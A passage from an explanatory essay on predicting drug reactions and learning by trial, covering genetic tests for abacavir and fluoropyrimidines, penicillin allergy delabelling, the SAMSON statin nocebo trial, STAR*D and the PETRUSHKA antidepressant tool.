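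A good fallback does not justify every such test. The same variant greatly increases the risk of liver injury from flucloxacillin, an antibiotic, but Negrini and colleagues put the rate of injury at only about 1 in 10,000 users. Even if every injury occurred in a carrier, screening 10,000 people with the same share of carriers would protect one person and deny the antibiotic to 599 who would have tolerated it. Doctors do not routinely test for the variant before prescribing flucloxacillin.

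American guidelines adopted abacavir screening in June 2008. *HLA-B\*57:01 screening and hypersensitivity reaction to abacavir between 1999 and 2016* (Mounzer, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) covers 9,619 patients who started the drug at US clinics. Definite or probable reactions fell from 1.3% of patients before the guideline changed to 0.2% in 2015, when doctors were screening 84% of patients first. Some of this fall may have occurred because the share of African American patients, who are less likely to carry HLA-B\*57:01, rose from 27% to 37%.

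### Chemotherapy that some people cannot break down

Fluoropyrimidines are a family of cancer drugs that includes fluorouracil and capecitabine, a tablet that the body turns into fluorouracil. The enzyme DPD breaks down more than 80% of fluorouracil, according to the US Food and Drug Administration notice *Safety labeling update for capecitabine and fluorouracil (5-FU)*. In a patient with too little DPD, the drug accumulates, so a standard dose acts as an overdose. This overdose can damage the nerves and the lining of the mouth and gut, and leave the patient with too few white blood cells to fight infection.

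Variants in the *DPYD* gene cause most DPD deficiency. Henricks, Lunenburg and colleagues (2018) report in *DPYD genotype-guided dose individualisation of fluoropyrimidine therapy in patients with cancer* that 3 to 5% of people in Western populations have a partial deficiency and between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 have a complete one. *Real‐world study on fluoropyrimidine‐related toxicity outcomes in cancer patients* reports that people with the deficiency have two to four times the usual risk of severe toxicity and 25 times the usual risk of death from treatment.

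A patient who stops taking a fluoropyrimidine may still not recover. In the University of Michigan's *How U-M research helped inform new FDA warning to protect cancer patients*, the pharmacy researcher Daniel Hertz says toxicity can begin within days and worsen over a week or a month, and at first is hard to tell from ordinary side effects. An antidote exists, but it must be given within 96 hours and is so expensive that many hospitals don't stock it.

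Patients who can't take a fluoropyrimidine also have worse alternatives than patients who can't take abacavir. Hertz notes that nearly all colorectal cancer patients start on a treatment that includes a fluoropyrimidine, so ruling the drugs out for every carrier would often mean withholding a standard treatment for a life-threatening disease. But the toxicity depends on how much of the drug builds up, so doctors can give carriers a lower dose, which isn't an option with abacavir.

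An early prospective study, *Upfront Genotyping of DPYD\*2A to Individualize Fluoropyrimidine Therapy* (2016), tested this with a single variant. Severe toxicity occurred in 28% of 18 carriers who started on about half the usual dose, compared with 73% of 48 carriers who had taken the full dose.

Henricks and colleagues then tested for four variants in 17 Dutch hospitals. Of the 1,103 patients in their analysis, 85 carried one copy of a variant and were due to start on a dose reduced by a quarter or a half. The table compares carriers' risk of severe toxicity with that of patients without the variant. The figures for carriers on a full dose come from an earlier pooled analysis of patients whose doctors did not know they had the variant.

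| Variant | Carriers in the Dutch study | Planned dose cut | Severe toxicity in the study | Relative risk at full dose | Relative risk in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPYD*2A | 16 | 50% | 31% | 2.87 | 1.31 |
| c.1679T>G | 1 | 50% | None | 4.30 | Too few patients |
| c.2846A>T | 17 | 25% | 47% | 3.11 | 2.00 |
| c.1236G>A | 51 | 25% | 39% | 1.72 | 1.69 |

Halving the dose worked fairly well. Cutting it by a quarter helped carriers of c.2846A>T somewhat and did almost nothing for carriers of c.1236G>A, the most common of the four variants. Overall, 39% of carriers still had severe toxicity, compared with 23% of non-carriers. One carrier died after mistakenly receiving the full dose for two cycles.

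This evidence is weaker than PREDICT-1's because the groups were small and were compared with patients from other studies. Henricks and colleagues considered a randomized trial unethical because doctors already knew that full doses were dangerous for carriers. A previous study had stopped early after a patient on an unadjusted dose died. The Dutch study also did not measure survival, so it can show that lower doses were safer for most groups, but not that they controlled the cancer as well as full doses did.

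### A price on delay

The FDA was slower to recommend testing than European regulators, who had done so since 2020. It first told doctors to discuss the risk with patients and consider a test, as The ASCO Post reported in *FDA Highlights Importance of DPD Deficiency Discussions With Patients*. On October 3, 2025, it added a boxed warning, its strongest kind, to the label for capecitabine. Shears, in *U-M research and outreach inform FDA action aimed at protecting cancer patients*, quotes the warning as telling doctors to test beforehand "unless immediate treatment is necessary". The FDA added a similar warning for fluorouracil in February 2026.

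Urgent treatment is an exception because delay can harm the patient. For a cancer patient, a week without treatment may be the largest part of *k*, the burden of predicting. Every patient who waits bears this burden, although only a few carry a variant.

The Dutch figures allow a rough estimate of how much harm from waiting for the test result would be acceptable. At the full-dose relative risks, the 85 carriers would have had about 43 cases of severe toxicity. They had 33, so the study prevented about ten, or one for every 110 patients tested. If everyone had to wait for the result, testing would be worthwhile only if the delay did the average patient less than about 1/110 as much harm as a case of severe toxicity. The true limit is higher, because this calculation leaves out deaths and the four patients with two variant copies, whom the researchers excluded. Henricks and colleagues think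 a full dose is likely to be fatal for such patients. Even so, the limit is low enough that a patient with a fast-growing tumour might reasonably start chemotherapy before the result arrives.

Most patients need not delay treatment to wait for the result if someone takes the sample early. *Implementation and feasibility of DPYD-guided fluoropyrimidine use in a gastrointestinal oncology clinic* (Norris, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Florida clinic that encouraged doctors to order the test when they first expected to use one of these drugs, even before settling on a treatment. Results took five days on average. Among patients who gave a sample before treatment and then received the chemotherapy, 93% had their result before the first dose, typically about two weeks before. Elsewhere, results often come too late. *UGT1A1 genotype testing for irinotecan*, a British guideline on a related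 test, lists a Philadelphia study in which only 57% of results were back when treatment began.

The financial cost looks modest beside the benefit. *Cost-effectiveness of DPYD genotyping prior to capecitabine administration for metastatic breast cancer* estimates it at $12,916 for each additional year of life in full health, well below the $100,000 that American analysts commonly accept. Some oncologists remain unconvinced, according to OncLive's *FDA Underscores Risks Associated With DPD Deficiency*, citing unstandardized tests, the loose connection between variants and enzyme activity, and the rarity of severe deficiency.

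### Starting low and adjusting

For a patient with partial deficiency, the FDA recommends an individualized dose. Many doctors use the prediction to set the first dose at half the usual amount, then try a higher one if the patient tolerates it well. For complete deficiency, the FDA recommends avoiding the drugs altogether because no dose has proved safe.

Starting carriers on a low dose protects them from toxicity but may leave some with too little of the drug to control their cancer. Underdosing is as hard to notice as a false exclusion, because a tumour that returns two years later might have returned anyway. Toxicity is easier to recognise, since diarrhoea appears within days and has an obvious cause. Some oncologists in Florida were reluctant to cut doses because of the risk of underdosing, especially when they hoped to cure the patient. Norris and colleagues responded with follow-up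 research in which reduced doses did not appear to worsen outcomes if doctors later raised them for patients who could tolerate more.

The second step, raising the dose, is easy to forget because a reduced dose becomes the default for every later cycle. Doctors in the Dutch study raised the dose for only 11 of the 85 carriers. Five of the 11 could stay on the higher dose, and the other six had to reduce it again or stop treatment. The Florida clinic's electronic treatment plan included a reminder in each cycle to consider raising the dose.

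Researchers disagree about the right starting dose for carriers of c.1236G>A. Henricks and colleagues suggested half the usual dose because a 25% cut had achieved little. *Pharmacokinetics of 5-Fluorouracil in Patients Treated With Capecitabine*, which measured drug levels in carriers' blood, found that half doses left them undertreated, and recommends a 25% cut. Enzyme activity varies considerably among people with this variant, so any single starting dose will be too high for some and too low for others. Both papers recommend adjusting the dose to what each patient tolerates.

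### Whom the tests miss

Most of the evidence comes from white patients, who made up 85% of those with a usable result in PREDICT-1 and 95% of those in the Dutch study. For abacavir, this seems to matter little. Negrini and colleagues cite a later American study, SHAPE, in which every patient with a confirmed reaction carried the variant, whether Black or white. However, fewer Black patients carry it. *HLA-B\*57:01 allele prevalence in HIV-infected North American subjects* (Small, Margolis and colleagues, 2017) reports the variant in 4.8% of white patients and 1.5% of African Americans. If carriers react equally often in both groups, screening 1,000 African Americans spares about seven people a reaction and denies the drug to about eight who would have tolerated it. The threshold stays at 1.1, but preventing each reaction takes more tests.

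The problem is more serious for DPD. The four variants in the Dutch study are mainly relevant to people of European descent, so a patient from another population may test negative while carrying a variant the test did not include. Testing for more variants helps, and the Florida clinic tests for eight, but longer lists still miss some. *Identification of a large DPYD gene deletion undetected by standard genotyping* describes a patient who had severe toxicity from capecitabine after a routine test did not detect that a large piece of the gene was missing.

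Many patients with normal DPD also become severely ill on these drugs. In the Dutch study, 231 of the 264 patients with severe toxicity had tested negative, as had three of the four who died. *Clinical implications of a gain-of-function genetic polymorphism in DPYD (rs4294451)* reports that the four-variant test identifies only 1 to 12% of patients who will have toxicity. The test can still be worth using, because it gives few false warnings and the people it identifies face a much higher risk of death. But a negative result rules out only a few known causes, so doctors have to watch patients who test negative as closely as they would without the test.

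A negative abacavir test is far more reassuring, but not a guarantee. Small and colleagues describe a British clinic where four of 739 patients tested developed symptoms that suggested a reaction, despite a negative result. Two of them had a patch test, and one was positive. Doctors should therefore stop abacavir if they suspect a reaction, even after a negative genetic test. Many of these suspicions will be mistaken. But a negative patch test can't rule out a reaction, and giving the drug again to find out could kill the patient, so someone who stops abacavir because of a wrong diagnosis has no safe way to restart it.

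## Supervised trials for penicillin allergy and statin side effects

Unlike a patient who has given up abacavir, someone who avoids penicillin can usually find out safely, in an afternoon, whether they need to. Very few people find out, although the allergy listed in their medical record is nearly always wrong. Once a record lists a penicillin allergy, doctors and prescribing software choose a different antibiotic, often for the rest of the patient's life. Caution is reasonable because a true allergy can cause anaphylaxis, a sudden reaction that can close the airway and kill.

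About 10% of patients have a penicillin allergy label, and more than 95% of those patients can take the drug, according to *Evaluating penicillin allergy clinical decision-making tools to enhance penicillin allergy delabeling*. Sandoe, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Penicillin allergy assessment pathway versus usual clinical care for primary care patients*, put the share of patients with a label at 5 to 8%, while *How to Define and Manage Low-Risk Drug Allergy Labels* gives under 1% to over 20%, depending on the population and region. By comparison, about half of the warnings from the genetic test for abacavir are wrong.

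At least three quarters of penicillin allergy labels appear by the age of three, often because someone mistook a viral rash for an allergy, according to VUMC's *world first clinical trial to help millions with penicillin allergies* (2023), an announcement from Vanderbilt University's medical centre. Other labels record a side effect, such as a headache, as if it were an allergy. Real allergies also fade, so a label that was correct when entered can become wrong. Blumenthal, Lu and colleagues (2018) note in *Risk of meticillin resistant Staphylococcus aureus and Clostridium difficile* that 80% of people with an immediate penicillin allergy no longer have it ten years later.

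### What second-choice antibiotics cost

Blumenthal and colleagues followed 64,141 British adults with a newly recorded penicillin allergy and 237,258 similar adults without one, for six years on average. Those with a recorded allergy took about four times as much of some alternative antibiotics, which often act on a wider range of bacteria and so encourage resistance. Their risk of acquiring MRSA, a bacterium that many common antibiotics can't kill, was 69% higher. Their risk of *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotic treatment, was 26% higher. The alternative drugs accounted for 55% of the extra MRSA and 35% of the extra *C. difficile*. The added risk to any one person is small, at 49 extra cases of MRSA and 27 of *C. difficile* per 100,000 people a year.

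*A rapid literature review of the impact of penicillin allergy* found the same link to MRSA in 11 of 13 studies. *Penicillin allergy de‐labelling by non‐allergy specialists in the elective surgical setting* cites research in which a label raised the odds of a surgical wound infection by 50%, but *Impact of penicillin allergy labels on surgical site infections*, which covers 4,085 operations at a Cambridge hospital trust, found no such increase.

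*Penicillin allergy labels increase risks of MRSA colonization* (Keum, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 125,792 American children who had a label with the same number who didn't. Over the study period, 0.6% of the labelled children and 0.3% of the others died. Differences in antibiotic treatment probably don't explain all of that gap. The researchers matched the children on age, sex and several diagnoses, but not on how often they had needed antibiotics, and a child who is often ill has more chances to acquire a label.

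In the randomized trial ALABAMA, Sandoe and colleagues offered an allergy assessment to half of 823 English adults with a penicillin allergy label and left the rest to usual care. Over the next year, 18% of the assessment group received penicillin for an infection for which it is the first choice, compared with 3% of the others. The groups did not differ significantly in how often treatment failed, how long symptoms lasted, or how many people died. But the trial was too small to detect the extra cases of MRSA and *C. difficile* that worried Blumenthal and colleagues. At their rates, about 400 labels would cause 0.3 extra cases in a year.

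If 50 of 1,000 patients labelled allergic to penicillin are in fact allergic, avoiding the drug spares 50 people a reaction and denies it to 950 who would tolerate it. Under the decision rule, avoiding penicillin for a single prescription is right if a reaction is more than 19 times as bad as taking the second-choice drug. Anaphylaxis at home could easily be that bad, so a doctor who sees the label late on a Friday is sensible to prescribe something else, but it is a mistake to keep avoiding penicillin for forty years without checking whether the patient is allergic.

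### Why false warnings last

When people avoid an option, they get no further evidence about it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the resulting bias the *hot stove effect*, after the cat that sits on a hot stove once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. They show that anyone who repeats what worked and drops what didn't will become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. The bias is strongest against risky and unfamiliar options, so people can seem timid even if they don't dislike risk.

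*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives a numerical example that a restaurant can illustrate. Suppose its meals are on average as good as eating at home, which counts as zero, but vary from visit to visit with a standard deviation of 1. A diner tries two meals, then goes back ten more times if their average is above zero and only once more if it is below.

After a good start, averaging +1, a diner eats ten more meals, and the expected average over all twelve is 2/12, or 0.17. After an equally bad start, averaging −1, the diner eats only one more meal, and the expected average over all three is −2/3, or −0.67. Good and bad starts are equally common, but the bad impressions persist, so the average rating across all such diners is −0.14, and 59% rate the restaurant below its true worth. If everyone with a bad start never returned, those figures would be −0.24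 and 68%.

None of these diners is prejudiced, since each averages their own meals. Denrell also considers ideal statistical learners, who take into account how few meals they have had. Their beliefs are right on average, but in the standard case most still underestimate the restaurant. Denrell and March point out that people would give more second chances if they learned more slowly or forgot bad experiences. But those people would also stay longer with options that really are bad.

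A penicillin allergy label is an extreme case, because one bad experience, perhaps at age two, can end all further trials. An assistant that follows a mistaken label will not discover the mistake either. If it steers 1,000 labelled patients away from penicillin, none will have a penicillin reaction, so its record will look perfect whether all of them are allergic or none are.

Banks have this problem with loans, because they must lend an applicant money to learn whether that person will repay it. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) shows that a model trained on such one-sided results may never correct its false rejections, no matter how long it collects data. Retraining can even make the model more confident. In a simple example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one kind of case, and every case it accepts turns out well.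 Training on those results alone raises its confidence to the maximum its settings allow.

Language models may make the same mistake when they advise people. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that models choosing repeatedly between options turned small, accidental differences into fixed preferences. The paper warns that confident advice from such a model could lead a person to commit too early and never return to a better alternative.

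An assistant can check its warnings about songs by playing a few of those songs at random. Giving penicillin to randomly chosen patients with an allergy label and sending them home would be unsafe, but a doctor can choose patients who are unlikely to react and watch them take it.

### Choosing who can safely try

PEN-FAST is a score that doctors use to make that choice. A patient gets two points if the reaction happened within the past five years. Anaphylaxis, a severe skin reaction or *angioedema* (swelling under the skin, often of the face or throat) adds two more, and a reaction that needed treatment adds one. *Drug allergy* gives these approximate risks:

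| PEN-FAST score | Chance of a positive allergy test |
|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1% |
| 1–2 | 5% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4–5 | 50% |

The score is not accurate enough to replace a test. *Efficacy of the PEN-FAST score in a French cohort of patients* reports on 622 people, 58 of whom tested positive. About 17 of the 58 had a score below three, while about 124 people with higher scores tested negative. Doctors who relied on the score alone would have sent the 17 home with penicillin and needlessly kept the 124 off it. A low score is also less reassuring where allergy is common. In a group where a third of the patients tested positive, 15% of those with low scores did too. No one has shown that the score works in children, who acquire most of the penicillin allergy labels.

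The PALACE trial used PEN-FAST only to decide who could safely try penicillin without a skin test. *Efficacy of a Clinical Decision Rule to Enable Direct Oral Challenge* (Copaescu, Vogrin and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, which recruited 382 adults with PEN-FAST scores below three at six specialist centres in North America and Australia. The researchers randomly assigned half to swallow penicillin under supervision straight away (a *direct oral challenge*). The other half first had the standard skin tests, which require a trained specialist, and then took the drug.

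Within an hour, one of 187 patients in the direct group and one of 190 in the skin-test group had an immune reaction to the drug, a rate of 0.5% in each. Over the next five days, there were nine further immune reactions in the direct group and ten in the skin-test group, none of them serious. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase in immediate reactions of up to 5 percentage points, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 1.24 points.

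Most of these patients scored zero or one, so PALACE provides less evidence about those who score two. It was also too small to measure the risk of a rare, severe reaction. *How to Define and Manage Low-Risk Drug Allergy Labels* cites a much larger count, from 112 observational studies of challenges by allergists. Severe reactions occurred in 0.06% of 26,595 patients, or about one in 1,700.

ALABAMA also suggests that skin tests are a poor substitute for taking the drug. Of 131 participants who had a skin test, only three tested positive. 128 of them then took penicillin by mouth, and 14 tested positive. Some of these 14 results may have come from expectation or coincidence, because the participants knew what they were taking. Including those who went straight to the oral challenge, 30 of the 365 people tested were positive, and the other 335 could use penicillin again.

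A supervised dose is a staged trial that gives the doctor a third choice besides trusting the allergy label and prescribing penicillin for use at home. Supervision reduces the harm of a reaction because staff can treat it immediately. One test can also guide all later prescriptions. If 1,000 labelled people each needed penicillin ten times in their lives, testing them all would cause about 50 supervised reactions and make the better drug available for 9,500 courses of treatment. ALABAMA's assessment cost £170 per patient.

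Doctors have begun to extend the method to people with more dangerous histories. *Amoxicillin Direct Oral Challenge in Hospitalized Patients With High-Risk Allergic Reactions* reports on a programme in which pharmacists arranged direct challenges with amoxicillin, a common penicillin. More than half of the patients reported past anaphylaxis or angioedema. The paper describes the method as reasonably safe once ten years have passed since the reaction. ALABAMA excluded patients with a history of anaphylaxis.

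Doctors rarely reverse a decision to avoid penicillin, although in principle they can do so at any time. Nobody in ALABAMA's usual-care group had an allergy test, and only two of the 446 people who received usual care had their allergy label removed within a year. CIDRAP, a news service on infectious diseases, reported in 2018 that fewer than 1% of patients with a recorded penicillin allergy had a proper evaluation, although testing takes under three hours and costs about $220.

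Doctors sometimes fail to remove a penicillin allergy label after a negative test, or restore it by mistake, according to *Risk of Self-Reported Penicillin Allergy Despite Removal of Penicillin Allergy Label*, a follow-up to PALACE. ALABAMA's researchers wrote to each participant's doctor asking them to correct the record, and set up alerts that appeared when the doctor prescribed an antibiotic. Within a year, 321 of the 335 people with a negative test had lost their label.

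### When people misread their own experience

Many people whose records list a penicillin allergy don't remember the reaction. People who give up statins, which lower cholesterol and help prevent heart attacks, usually remember their side effects clearly, and some have tried the drugs several times. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) cites placebo-controlled trials with more than 80,000 participants in which statins caused no more symptoms than placebo. That average offers little reassurance to someone whose legs ache, because they might be an exception.

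Howard and colleagues' trial, SAMSON, tested this one person at a time. Its 60 participants had given up statins because of intolerable symptoms that began within two weeks of starting them. Each received twelve bottles to use in random order, one a month for a year. Four contained a statin, four contained identical placebo tablets and four were empty. Participants rated their symptoms daily on a phone app, from 0 for none to 100 for the worst imaginable. If the symptoms became unbearable, they could stop that month's tablets and start the next bottle when the new month began.

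The average score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin. Placebo therefore produced 7.4 of the 8.3 extra points, or about 90%. This is a *nocebo effect*, in which expecting harm causes real symptoms. Twenty-three people had to stop at least one placebo month early, compared with 26 for statin months. The difference in scores between statin and placebo was not statistically significant, although that doesn't rule out a small effect of the drug.

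The researchers had planned to calculate the nocebo share separately for each participant, but the method failed because some people felt no worse on statins than when they took nothing. It gave an average of 2.2, with a confidence interval from −62 to 67. An independent statistician advised them to pool the scores, which produced the 90% figure. The change matters little for the main finding, since the three averages show that placebo and statin months were about equally unpleasant.

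StatinWISE, a similar trial with 200 patients, also found almost the same symptoms on statin and placebo. According to *Why Do I Get Side Effects?*, the trial alternated two-month periods of statin and placebo but had no periods without tablets. It therefore couldn't distinguish symptoms that the placebo caused from aches that people would have had anyway.

SAMSON's participants had learned the wrong lesson from their earlier statin use because of how they had tried the drug. People tend to stop taking tablets when they feel worst and restart when they feel well, so symptoms that come and go will seem to improve after stopping and return after restarting, whatever is in the tablet. The patients had also always taken the statin expecting side effects, so they couldn't tell the drug's effects from those of the expectation. Quick relief after stopping doesn't prove that the statin caused the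 symptoms either, because symptom scores fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when people stopped a statin and on 60% when they stopped a placebo.

The results gave the participants information about themselves that no average could. A doctor who knew only that statins are usually harmless would have given the same advice to four participants whose experiences differed. Participant 53, who had previously given up two statins, had almost no side effects all year. Participant 10 had intense symptoms throughout, with or without tablets. Participant 45 felt similarly ill on statin and placebo. Participant 22 did not have extreme symptoms in the first statin month, but had them as soon as the second and third began, and withdrew.

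Each participant discussed their own results with a doctor and a nurse. Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 were back on statins, including ten who had stopped tablets early during the trial because of side effects. Another 18 still refused statins because of side effects. SAMSON had no comparison group that received only reassurance, so it can't show how many would have restarted without seeing their own data. Repeatedly starting and stopping tablets may also have helped by making people less afraid of them.

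### What makes a trial reversible

SAMSON was a collection of *N-of-1 trials*, in which a single patient tries treatments in turn and serves as their own comparison. Doctors normally use this method only when the patient's condition is stable, since otherwise a change from one month to the next might come from the illness itself. The treatment must also start working quickly, wear off quickly (a short *washout*) so that one period doesn't affect the next, and cause no lasting harm. The patient or doctor must be able to detect its effects within each period. If possible, the patient should not know which treatment they are taking.

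All of these conditions except the last also make a good working definition of a reversible trial. A person can safely learn by trying something if its effects appear soon and disappear soon after the person stops, and if stopping puts them back where they started. Blinding, the last condition, makes the result more trustworthy but doesn't make a bad result easier to undo.

Howard and colleagues designed SAMSON to meet these conditions. They accepted only people whose symptoms had started within two weeks, and excluded anyone who had had dangerous side effects such as *rhabdomyolysis*, a severe breakdown of muscle. Someone who stopped on the first day of every statin month would have taken only four statin tablets all year. The participants had already given up statins, so they lost no protection during the months without them. But the one-month periods were too short to test for symptoms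 that take three months to develop.

A penicillin challenge meets the definition for most low-risk patients if trained staff are present, but trying abacavir does not, because a first reaction can make the next dose deadly.

Statins meet this condition only in part. A patient can learn within weeks whether they tolerate the tablets, but not whether the tablets prevent a heart attack, which may take decades to happen and can be fatal. Someone who never has one can't tell whether the drug is the reason, so patients have to rely on predictions from large trials to judge the benefit.

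## Choosing an antidepressant

Unlike people on statins, people taking an antidepressant can usually tell whether they feel better, as well as whether they tolerate the drug. But each attempt takes a month or two, and they are ill while they wait. An N-of-1 trial is rarely practical because the drugs work slowly and depression can lift or return by itself. So doctors choose a drug, wait, and try another if it fails.

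Most people can stop an antidepressant without lasting harm, although they may have to lower the dose gradually. The stakes are therefore much lower than with abacavir, but several failed trials in a row can take up most of a year.

### Trial and error in STAR*D

The largest study of this process is STAR*D, a US trial that enrolled 4,041 adults with depression at 41 clinics. Everyone started on citalopram, an SSRI, which is a common type of antidepressant that acts on serotonin. Those who did not recover could try up to three more steps, switching treatments or adding another at each one. Each step lasted about 12 weeks. The aim was *remission*, meaning few or no symptoms.

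The study's summary paper, *Acute and longer-term outcomes in depressed outpatients* (2006), put the cumulative remission rate after four steps at 67%. A reanalysis of the patient records, *What are the treatment remission, response and extent of improvement rates* (Pigott, Kim and colleagues, 2023), put it at 35%.

| | Remission, 2006 summary | Remission, 2023 reanalysis | Left the study after this step (reanalysis) |
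|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 36.8% | 25.5% | 34.5% |
| Step 2 | 30.6% | 21.3% | 35.5% |
| Step 3 | 13.7% | 13.2% | 46.2% |
| Step 4 | 13.0% | 10.4% | Not given |
| All steps | 67% | 35.0% | |

The 2006 summary used a questionnaire that patients filled in at the clinic. Pigott and colleagues used telephone interviews by assessors who did not know which treatment the patient was receiving, as the study's protocol had specified. They also left out 931 patients who had no interview score showing at least moderate symptoms at the start. When they used questionnaire scores in place of missing final interviews, the rate rose to 41.3%. The original investigators reject the reanalysis, arguing that it removed many patients who had improved.

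About 19 of the 32 points between the two totals arise because many patients never went on to the next treatment. The 67% is a projection of what would have happened if nobody had dropped out, assuming that those who left would have done as well as those who stayed. The same projection with the reanalysis's lower step rates gives 54%, so the other 13 or so points come from how the researchers measured remission and whom they counted.

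The first choice is especially important because many people give up after one drug fails. Trying the drugs in a better order could therefore affect whether they recover at all, not just how soon. In the reanalysis, 794 of the 1,089 remissions, or 73%, came in the first step.

STAR*D could not show how much trying drugs in a better order would help. Among patients who switched drugs in the second step, 16.3% went into remission on bupropion, 16.2% on sertraline and 19.3% on venlafaxine. The three drugs may work for the same people, in which case predicting which one to try would not help, or they may work for different people. If no patient would recover on more than one of them, a perfect predictor would bring 52% into remission at that step instead of about 17%. Each patient tried only one of the three at that step, so the averages fit either explanation. STAR*D also had no placebo group,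 so nobody knows how many patients would have recovered anyway.

### What a failed trial costs

A patient who tries an antidepressant that doesn't work mainly loses time. *Algorithm-guided treatment for major depressive disorder versus treatment as usual* (Rkman, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical length of a treatment step at 9 to 10 weeks, so someone who needs four steps may be in treatment for about nine months. In ordinary practice it can take longer, because doctors often leave patients on a drug that isn't working. Under the decision rule, this time counts as a loss only if a different first choice would have worked sooner, which it would not have if the drugs are interchangeable.

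An antidepressant can cause side effects such as nausea, sleepiness, weight gain and sexual problems even if it works. These usually end when the person stops taking it, but they are a common reason for stopping.

Patients who drop out may never try a treatment that would have helped them. STAR*D's planners expected 20.7% of patients to leave during the study, but 53.7% did. Some may have left because they felt better, but Pigott and colleagues cite placebo-controlled trials in which people who dropped out were more likely to have had side effects or new suicidal thoughts. A bad first experience may put someone off antidepressants altogether.

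The most serious risk is suicide, so even a trial of an ordinary antidepressant could have an irreversible outcome. In *Restoring STAR\*D*, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2025) counted patients who began a treatment step without frequent thoughts of suicide or death but then had them at least several times a week. This happened to 9.0% of patients on citalopram and 12.9% of those who later switched drugs. One treatment had already failed to help the second group, so the difference may reflect their illness rather than the new drugs.

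STAR*D assigned two add-on drugs at random, so a difference between them is harder to attribute to differences between the patients. New suicidal thoughts occurred in 13.9% of patients who added buspirone, an anti-anxiety drug, and 3.6% of those who added bupropion. Xu and colleagues, who measured suicidal thoughts but not attempts, know of no explanation and no other study with the same result, so it could be a chance finding.

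Some people also report sexual problems that continue after they stop an SSRI. These cases seem rare, but there is no reliable estimate of how often they occur. A prediction model trained on eight-week drug trials can't predict harm that shows up only after treatment ends.

### How PETRUSHKA ranks the drugs

*Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025) describes PETRUSHKA, a web-based tool that a patient and doctor use together before choosing an antidepressant. The tool first predicts how severe the patient's symptoms would be after eight weeks on fluoxetine, a common SSRI. The researchers trained this part on the records of 187,757 English patients, using facts such as age, weight, smoking, other illnesses and past treatment.

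The tool then adjusts the prediction for each of the other drugs, using data on about 40,000 participants in 130 blinded trials. For example, if the predicted symptom score on fluoxetine is 12 and such a patient is estimated to score 2 points lower on another drug, the prediction for that drug is 10. It makes similar predictions about whether the patient will stop taking each drug and about 30 side effects.

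Next, the patient says which side effects they most want to avoid. Expected symptoms, the chance of stopping the drug and side effects each count for a third of a drug's final score, and the tool weights the individual side effects according to the patient's answers. The doctor can exclude drugs for medical reasons. The patient sees the three highest-scoring drugs, with the chance of each side effect they care about, but learns a drug's name only after choosing it.

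An invented example shows how much the patient's answers can matter. The tool makes the same medical predictions for two patients. It predicts that drugs A and B will be equally effective and equally easy to stay on, but will have different side effects. On a scale where 1 is best, A scores 0.9 for avoiding sexual problems and 0.3 for avoiding weight gain, while B scores 0.4 and 0.8. If the first patient cares only about weight, side effects add 0.10 points to A's total and 0.27 to B's, so the tool recommends B. If the second patient cares only about sexual problems, side effects add 0.30 points to A's total and 0.13 to B's, so the tool recommends A.

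### The PETRUSHKA trial

*A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues, March 2026) reports a trial in Brazil, Canada and the UK that randomly assigned 540 adults with depression to the PETRUSHKA tool or usual care. Within eight weeks, 17% of the PETRUSHKA group and 27% of the usual-care group had stopped taking the drug they were first prescribed. Most of the difference came from side effects, which led 9% of the PETRUSHKA group and 16% of the usual-care group to stop.

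Staying on a drug is an imperfect sign that it suits someone. People may stay on one because they helped choose it, and stopping a drug that isn't working is often the right decision. Symptoms at eight weeks did not differ significantly between the groups, according to Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026).

At 24 weeks, patients in the PETRUSHKA group rated their depression at 7.1 on average, against 9.2 in the usual-care group, on a scale from 0 to 27. They also reported less anxiety. But only 129 people in each group, fewer than half of those who joined, gave a depression score. If the missing PETRUSHKA patients were doing about two points worse than the missing usual-care patients, the groups would have had the same average.

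The patients also knew whether they had used the tool, which could have influenced how they felt and how they answered. Expectations strongly affected side effects in SAMSON, so someone who believes a drug was chosen to spare them nausea may well feel less of it. Psychiatric News reports that assessors who did not know patients' groups found no significant difference in symptoms at 8 or 24 weeks. The evidence that PETRUSHKA keeps people on their first drug is therefore considerably better than the evidence that it relieves depression.

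The benefit appeared mainly in primary care, where 16% of the PETRUSHKA group stopped early, compared with 28% of the others. Gregory Simon, a psychiatrist who wrote an editorial about the trial, suggests that the tool helps psychiatrists less because they know more about the newer drugs. That may be true, but subtracting the primary-care patients from the total leaves only 33 people who saw a specialist.

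### Preferences or prediction?

The University of Oxford (2026), which developed PETRUSHKA, described it as the first clinical prediction tool in mental health shown to be effective. However, the trial tested the predictions as part of a package, so they may not be what helped. Patients in the PETRUSHKA group also had a structured conversation about side effects, a say in the choice and, often, a different drug.

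The way the tool calculates side effects suggests that much of the personalization comes from the patient's answers about preferences. Ostinelli and colleagues estimated each person's risk of a side effect on one reference drug. For each other drug, they multiplied the odds by a ratio that is the same for every patient. If mirtazapine carries a higher risk of weight gain than sertraline for one patient, it does so for all of them, and only the size of the gap varies. The same is true of the predicted chance of stopping treatment. Only the symptom predictions can favor different drugs for different patients before their preferences are considered.

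The two groups also took different drugs. Psychiatric Times lists mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine as the top choices with PETRUSHKA, and sertraline, citalopram and fluoxetine as the most common prescriptions in usual care. If patients generally tolerate the first three better, doctors could have achieved part of the benefit by prescribing those drugs more often, without making predictions or asking patients anything. To check this, researchers would need a third group of patients, randomly assigned drugs in the same proportions as the PETRUSHKA group.

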